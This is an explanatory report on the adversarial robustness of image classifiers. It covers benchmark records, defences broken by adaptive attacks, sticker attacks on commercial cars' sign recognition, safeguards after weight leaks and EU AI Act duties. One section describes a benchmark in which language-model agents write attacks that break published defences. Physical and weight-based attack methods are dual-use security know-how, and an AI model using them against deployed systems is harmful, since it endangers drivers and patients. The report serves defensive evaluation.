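The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 that has held up is 73.71% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) achieved it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* with adversarial training on a very large set of synthetic images. Their network still led RobustBench's list on 2 April 2026. The best entry in late 2020 had a robust accuracy of 65.87%.

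The second-ranked network has a higher AutoAttack figure than the leading one. It is the leading network with MeanSparse, which is added to a trained network to remove small variations of its internal features around their average. MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack figure from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack with BPDA then reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the original figure. BPDA probably lowers the figure because it restores the gradients that MeanSparse removes along with the variations. Similarly, on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, MeanSparse seemed to raise a network from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 42.25%.

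These drops are only 2 to 3 points because the underlying network was adversarially trained, but they erased the whole claimed improvement. RobustBench had not marked either AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable, so the warning described earlier did not detect the problem.

Papers also still cite superseded figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 75.28%. It counts 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 list, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%, and the newest dates from 2024. Developers have to submit their networks, so the list could be missing a better one.

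### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether larger networks and more data would bring robust accuracy close to 100%. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted formulas to the resulting loss, which combines clean and attacked images. For synthetic images of perfect quality, one of these formulas is

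$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, α and β are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training images.

In this fit, the floor $E$ is 0.48, and $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations would bring the loss down to 0.53. That is thousands of times more computation than the record network took, which was a little over $10^{21}$ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the floor into a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that reaching it would take $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024.

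The prediction extrapolates about a billion times beyond the largest training run, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. It also applies to one family of networks, one training method and one dataset, and a new method could have a different ceiling. The shorter-range conclusion that enlarging current networks won't raise the best figure by much is safer.

To see where a ceiling might come from, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, to classify the 2,629 test images that their network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. The people averaged about 64% accuracy, and GPT-4 scored 44%. Assuming the people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

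Bartoldson and colleagues call 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly show the original class. For 39% of these, most people chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

This is weak evidence for a human limit. All three participants belonged to the research team. They also did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals, so they misclassified more than a tenth of the originals. Perhaps a third of the missing 10% is therefore unrelated to the attack. The attack also did not target the participants, so 90.46% measures how many images still show their class, not how robust human vision is.

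The invalid images support Fort's complaint that some successful attacks shouldn't count, this time with a tally over a full test set. They also give a rough check on new claims. A classifier with well over 90% robust accuracy at this budget would have to predict the original class for images in which people can no longer see it, so it is more likely that the attack failed to find some adversarial examples.

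### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric reason why robust accuracy has stayed so low. They take all the images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence and estimate how many independent directions this set extends in.

To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and change the pixels along the gradient until the network is more than 90% sure that it sees a cat. They repeat this many times and measure how the results vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, the effective number of dimensions is

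$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the images vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. If they vary equally in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072.

For an ordinary network, $d$ was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The network therefore confidently accepts a vast number of images that no person would call a cat, and most of the samples look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential misalignment" because the volume of a set usually grows exponentially with its dimension. A set that extends in nearly every direction also passes close to almost any image, so a small change to a photograph of a dog is enough to move it into the set.

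They tested this idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions, and random starting points lay further from their class sets. But even the most robust networks had a $d$ of about 250. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, a few classes had dimensions of about 80 to 140, and some of their samples were recognisable as a deer, a dog or a horse.

The argument makes it plausible that networks with AutoAttack figures above 70% still have many undiscovered adversarial examples, but it doesn't establish how far any particular figure will fall. The evidence from real networks is a correlation, and only a simplified mathematical model links dimension directly to distance. A high dimension may also be partly a result of the short distance, rather than its cause. Each sample begins as independent noise, so if the network accepts an image close to the starting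 point, the collected samples will vary in almost as many directions as the noise did.

A claim of high robust accuracy for a network with a dimension in the thousands would still not fit the pattern of the other networks and would deserve a closer look. It is unknown whether this check would expose the defences that collapsed under AutoAttack, because none of them was among the 18.

### Attacks written by language models

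A figure can also stand because no expert has spent time attacking the defence. Automation could change that. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can break defences on their own. Each model worked as an agent that could read files, write and run code, and react to the results. It received a defence's code and 1,000 images and had to return altered images within the budget.

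The benchmark has 75 implementations. Carlini and colleagues began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could run the code from only 46 of these papers, which gave 51 implementations. The other 24 come from a Google course on evaluating robustness, whose creators rewrote published defences to be as simple and readable as possible.

An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. In the March 2025 version, the best agent on the real code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real implementations (21%) and 13 of the 24 simplified ones (54%). An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the simplified implementations, 18 of 24 (75%), but only 13% of the real ones.

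The agents worked in four stages, and the counts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show where it got stuck on the real code:

| Stage | Implementations that passed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as one function from image to class probabilities | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Find adversarial examples with one gradient step | 13 |
| Find them with PGD | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came before the agent had computed any gradients. Research code often mixes the defence with a thousand unrelated lines and may depend on software that is years out of date. No model broke any of the 16 implementations written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The simplified code removes these obstacles and leaves mainly the problem of finding the weakness. Much of the gap therefore comes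 from programming difficulties, which give a defence no lasting protection.

The agents also had trouble with masked gradients. In one case, the model replaced an operation that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. The model never found a way to repair a gradient that misled PGD.

Results improved within months. In the ICML 2025 version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. The newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and 79% on its own.

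No one appears to have published results for later models. The project's public collection of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so current agents can probably break more than 37%, but how much more is unknown.

The remaining 63% includes defences that the agents shouldn't be expected to break. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so even a perfect copy of AutoAttack would count as a failure against it.

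Cost matters as much as the success rate. An attempt in the March version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, while an expert might need days. At that price, a developer can afford to run such an agent against a new defence before publishing a claim of robustness, and an attacker who has the weights and the code can afford to run one too.

### Larger budgets and other kinds of change

Even an accurate figure applies only to the budget used in the test. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) uses this rule to check its attacks, and the accuracy of both its networks fell steadily as the budget increased.

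The claimed figure can fall steeply. JEM-10, a randomised classifier by Grathwohl et al., had a clean accuracy of 91%, but in Croce and Hein's tests it kept 47.97% at ε = 4/255 and only 9.92% at 8/255. Even an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell below 50% accuracy once PGD could change each value by more than 8 steps, according to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019).

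Results under different norms are hard to compare because each budget allows changes that the other forbids. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, lets an attacker change a single colour value by 127 steps out of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits each change to 8 steps but lets the attacker change all 3,072 values, for a total ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A network can therefore do well under one norm and badly under the other, as the certified network from Lai and colleagues did. Training against one attack may not even protect against other attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, resisted that attack but didn't seem to resist others.

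Rotations and shifts fall outside all of these budgets. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change a value by the full 255 steps where black meets white, yet a person would hardly notice. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which rotations and shifts fooled leading classifiers. It also cites a study in which changing an image's hue and saturation, but not its brightness, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

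Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 ImageNet classifiers using changes that were often obvious but left the object recognisable. These included coloured geometric patterns laid over the image, added objects, blur and artistic styles. None of these attacks needed the model's weights. Averaged over all types of change, they fooled the best classifier, DINOv2-G, on 10.3% of the images it had got right, and classifiers with ordinary supervised training on 34.3%. Six people who saw images with one of the geometric patterns stayed above 93% accuracy however strong the pattern was.

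Training on ten times as many images lowered the attacks' success rate by only about 3 percentage points. Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three ResNet50 networks further on images with geometric patterns. This helped the networks handle patterns of a different shape, but not patterns in new colours.

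## Deciding on deployment in a safety-critical system

A robust accuracy of 70% means that the attacks in the test made the classifier fail on 30% of the images. How much danger that creates depends on how many images the attacker can choose from. If an attack works on a share $q$ of images and the attacker has $n$ independent images, the chance that at least one works is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If the attacker succeeds on each image independently with probability $q$ = 0.3, the chance of at least one success in ten images is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Against the record CIFAR-10 network, which has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, the attacker would have a 95% chance. Keeping the chance below 1% would require a robust accuracy of about 99.9%.

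The formula assumes that one error is enough to cause harm, that the attacker's images resemble the test images, and that the classifier's errors on them are independent. Errors on ten photographs of the same stop sign are not independent. If the classifier gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, the chance of at least one error stays at 30%. Errors on photographs of ten different signs are closer to independent.

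The attacker must also be able to discard failed images without consequences. An attacker with the weights can do this easily by testing all ten images on a private copy and using only one that works. Without the weights, the attacker has to test them on the real system, where the operator may notice the failures.

An attacker who wants a hospital's classifier to misread one patient's scan can't choose the image, so the estimated chance of success is 30%. An attacker who wants to cause a crash at any junction in a city can choose which sign to attack. The estimates for both are minimums if the attacker has the weights, since a better attack would work on more images.

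### From a test file to a road sign

In a benchmark, the attacker supplies a file with exact pixel values, and the classifier classifies it once. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only the sticker. The printer alters its colours, and the camera films it from a changing distance and angle, in whatever light there is. A change of 8 steps out of 255 in a pixel value could easily be lost in printing or filming.

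A sticker doesn't have to stay within 8 steps, and the attacker can design it to work on average over many simulated distances and angles. The benchmark figure therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how well a system resists stickers.

The deployed system also captures many images of the sign. A car at 25 mph covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 2.7 seconds, during which a camera running at 20 frames per second records about 54 images. Software then combines the results from these images and determines whether to show a warning or brake.

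### Tests on four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, measured how well academic attacks work on cars that people can buy. The team borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, giving five car-sign pairs.

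The researchers chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that use stickers to hide a sign from the system. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three. Because they didn't have the cars' weights, they designed each sticker on two public surrogate models. They tested 30 combinations, with three drives for each, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

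| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations tested | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |

The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two worked on all three drives, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. No attack hid the speed limit sign from any car. FTE had the best record on academic models, and its developers had reported fooling a commercial car of an unnamed model, but it failed on all 30 of its drives here. However, each combination was tested on only three drives, and an attack that works 63% of the time would fail on all three in about 5% of cases.

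Part of the explanation may be that the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach. To make the car see a fake sign, it has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability $f_j$ on stretch $j$ of the road, and one stretch is long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, the two chances are

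$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_j f_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_j (1-f_j)$$

With five stretches and a 30% chance of success on each, the attacker hides a real sign 0.24% of the time but gets a fake one accepted 83% of the time. These formulas also suggest that the low test speed favoured the cars, because if a car needs one second to memorise a sign, the last 30 metres contain about 13 stretches at 5 mph but fewer than three at 25 mph.

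Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that the attacks fooled had a memory of stop signs. A simpler explanation for most of the failed attacks is that stickers designed on public models didn't transfer to the cars' networks.

Wang and colleagues also tested printed attacks on academic models whose weights the attacker had, and used the formula to estimate the effect of memory. RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% of approaches, and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. SIB still hid the sign on 45.1% of approaches, which is far too often for a safety-critical system. The true rates may be higher, because the formula treats the stretches as independent, and a sticker that works at 20 metres will often work at 15 metres too.

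Fake signs look more dangerous than hidden ones. SIB's version for creating fake signs reached an estimated 87.6% with the weights and 64.2% by transfer, compared with 12.4% for hiding a sign by transfer. The car tests didn't include fake signs, so the 28 failures aren't evidence that cars are safe from them.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an earlier study, reports a more alarming result, that printed signs made without the system's weights consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. This is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, who also found one car that some attacks fooled every time. Together, the studies suggest that transferred attacks work on a few systems and fail on most. They provide little evidence about an attacker who has extracted the weights from a car, but the manufacturer has those weights and can test attacks that use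 them.

### The accuracy cost of a robust model

Robust models make more errors on ordinary images than ordinary models do, whether or not anyone attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel measured this loss of accuracy for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists. He compared each model's clean accuracy with that of the best ordinary model for the same dataset, and with that of an ordinary model of the same architecture. For about half of the models, he had to substitute a related architecture, so the last column below includes only exact matches.

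| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model (points) | Gap to the same architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

Comparing robust and ordinary models of the same architecture gives the better estimate of how much robust training reduces clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer designs. The larger gap between robust models and the best ordinary model still matters to an owner who could deploy any model. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so they make about 13 times as many errors on unaltered images.

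The calculation by Raff and colleagues, which weighed this loss against the harm from attacks, assumed that a robust model handles attacked images as well as any others. It is more realistic to use the measured robust accuracy $R$. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the robust model then causes less total harm when

$$\frac{k\,p}{1-p} > \frac{z}{R}$$

where $z$ is the loss of clean accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are adversarial, and $k$ the harm from an adversarial error relative to an ordinary one. For a typical CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, $z$ is about 0.08 and $R$ about 0.53, so the right side is about 0.15. If one input in a million is adversarial, an adversarial error has to be about 150,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify the robust model. That is plausible if an ordinary error causes a brief false warning and an attack causes a crash. It is implausible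 if both errors have the same consequence, and the owner may then do better to keep the ordinary model and add other safeguards.

### Safeguards after a leak

Most safeguards either make the weights harder to get or make attacks harder for someone who doesn't have them. Once an attacker has the weights, a safeguard is useful only if it still leaves something the attacker doesn't know or something besides the classifier that they must fool.

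| Safeguard | Does it still help after a leak? |
|---|---|
| Query limits | Hardly, since the attacker prepares images offline |
| Secret preprocessing | Only if the secret did not leak too |
| Protected hardware | Not for the leaked version, though it may protect the next one |
| A second sensor | Yes, if the attacker has to fool it separately |
| Several different models | Only a little, and less if they all leaked |
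| Human review | Yes, if a person sees the image in time |
| Retraining | Partly, if the new weights stay secret |

Secret preprocessing is the easiest of these to overrate. Only a server can keep the key separate from the model, and even an attacker without the key can design an image that works on average over many possible keys. An owner who relies on a key should therefore test the system against an attacker who has the weights and guesses the key, and against one who has both the weights and the key.

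A second source of information helps most when it fails for different reasons than the classifier does. A map that lists speed limits doesn't depend on what the camera sees, so a sticker can't change it. A second camera that feeds the same network adds much less. Other kinds of sensors can also be attacked, and Wang and colleagues note that researchers have spoofed or jammed lidar and radar. The owner also has to decide what happens when the sources disagree, because the second source provides no protection if the system always follows the camera.

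Human review suits a medical scan better than a braking decision, because the reviewer needs time. It also works only if the attacked images reach the reviewer. Many systems send people only the images on which the classifier is unsure, and an attacker with the weights can make the classifier very confident in the wrong class. Reviewing every decision with serious consequences avoids this problem.

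### Do old adversarial examples work after retraining?

Most adversarial examples made with a leaked model may still work on a newly trained replacement. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Post-breach Recovery* on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, face recognition and skin cancer diagnosis. They trained each new version from scratch with the same architecture and task data, but added different computer-generated images to each training set to make the versions less alike.

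The attacker had the leaked weights and tried to make the classifier output one particular wrong class. On average, the attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on the leaked version and 86.6% on the next version. The new random starting weights and added images made little difference because both versions learned similar boundaries between the classes from the same data.

These networks had no adversarial training. For adversarially trained networks, the best comparison is the transfer test by Mądry and colleagues, in which the surrogate was an independently trained copy of the target. The attack lowered the target's accuracy by about 37 points when it used the target's own weights and by about 23 when it used the copy's, so retraining the target would have regained about 14 points.

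New training data or a different architecture should reduce transfer further, but new data can take many years to collect. Shan and colleagues mention a skin cancer dataset of about 10,000 images that took 20 years to assemble. They also tried methods that train models to have different weaknesses. As successive replacements, these models withstood fewer than two leaks on average.

Their own system, Neo, adds a filter to the new model. An attack made on the leaked model usually fits that model better than its replacement, so the filter compares the two. It takes the class $y$ that the new model $F_{\text{new}}$ outputs for an image, and computes the loss $\ell$ for that class under the new model and every leaked model $F_j$:

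$$\Delta(x) = \max_j\left[\,\ell(F_{\text{new}}(x), y) - \ell(F_j(x), y)\,\right]$$

Suppose the leaked model gives the wrong class a probability of 99.9% for an adversarial image, and the new model gives that class 30%, still its highest probability. The losses are about 0.001 and 1.204, a difference of about 1.2. For a genuine image with probabilities of 95% and 93%, the difference is about 0.02. The filter rejects images whose difference exceeds a threshold, which the owner sets using genuine images.

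After one leak, Neo's filter caught at least 99.3% of the adversarial images while wrongly rejecting 5% of genuine ones. An attacker who has collected several leaked versions can attack them all together, and the resulting images fit each version less closely, which makes them harder to catch. After seven leaks on CIFAR-10, the filter caught 81%. Shan and colleagues report that Neo withstood between 7 and 11 leaks on average, depending on the task and attack. When the attacker used the leaked model to create new versions of their own, the average for CIFAR-10 under PGD fell from 7.1 leaks to 5.4.

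These results are too weak for most safety-critical uses. Shan and colleagues count a model as recovered if attacks succeed no more than 20% of the time, but at a 20% success rate, an attacker with ten independent images has an 89% chance that at least one works. Wrongly rejecting 5% of genuine images would mean about one false alarm per second for a camera that takes 20 frames per second. The filter has to run every leaked model on each image, which raised the time per ImageNet image from 13 to 91 milliseconds after seven leaks. Neo's developers ran these tests themselves, so their claims deserve the same caution as those for other defences.

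Retraining doesn't help much if the owner sends the new model to every device, where the attacker can extract it again. It is most useful for a model on a server, after the owner has noticed the breach and fixed the vulnerability. Until then, the owner should assume that the old white-box figure still applies. Before putting the replacement into service, the owner should test it with adversarial examples made on the leaked version.

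### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that affect people's safety. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. The attacks listed in the article include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", such as adversarial examples.

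Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack or whether to assume that the attacker has the weights. Cybersecurity measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't expressly require a figure for accuracy under attack. It does require appropriate robustness throughout the system's life, which is a good reason to repeat the robustness tests. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

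The article leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those used in machine-learning research. Until there is an agreed test, a provider will probably have to justify its own choice of threat model.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August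 2030.

The regulation also lets some products meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. That could satisfy the legal duty without giving the owner a measurement of how the classifier performs under a white-box attack.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to every dangerous product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the changes, explains that machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, where the full high-risk rules don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to write similar requirements into the machinery rules. A manufacturer of vehicles or machines should therefore check which section covers its product before relying on either date.

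### A sample robustness claim

A useful claim lets someone else repeat the test and decide when the result no longer applies. The example below uses invented figures for an invented traffic-sign classifier in a delivery van.

| Item | Claim |
|---|---|
| System | Sign classifier version 4.2, with its camera software |
| Permitted use | Reminding the driver of signs; the van must not set its speed or skip braking on this classifier's answer alone |
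| Access assumed | White-box: the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the preprocessing code, since all three are in the van |
| Budget | Changes of up to 8/255 per colour value (ℓ∞); in a separate test, stickers on up to 10% of a stop sign |
| Attacks on image files | AutoAttack; PGD with 1,000 steps, ten restarts and two losses; an adaptive attack through the camera's compression step; results combined image by image |
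| Attacks on real signs | Stickers designed with the weights, over 60 drives at 15 to 35 mph in daylight |
| Date | 5 October 2026 |
| Result on image files | Clean accuracy 93.0%; robust accuracy at most 70.0% on 2,000 images, with a standard error of 1.0 point |
| Result on real signs | The system missed the stop sign on 9 of 60 drives |
| Outside the claim | Fake signs, larger stickers, darkness and rain |
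| Events that require a new test | Any change to the weights, camera or preprocessing; a new permitted use; a published attack that clearly lowers the figure for a similar model; an unexplained error on the road; otherwise, 12 months after the test |

With only 60 drives, the true rate of missed signs could plausibly be from about 8% to 26%. This range and the 70% figure both support the limit on permitted use, because an attacker who can choose among several signs would probably find one that works.

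The claim already covers an attacker who has the weights, so a leak isn't on the list of events. If the owner had claimed a black-box figure for a model on a server, a leak would immediately invalidate that figure, and the owner would need a white-box figure ready to replace it.
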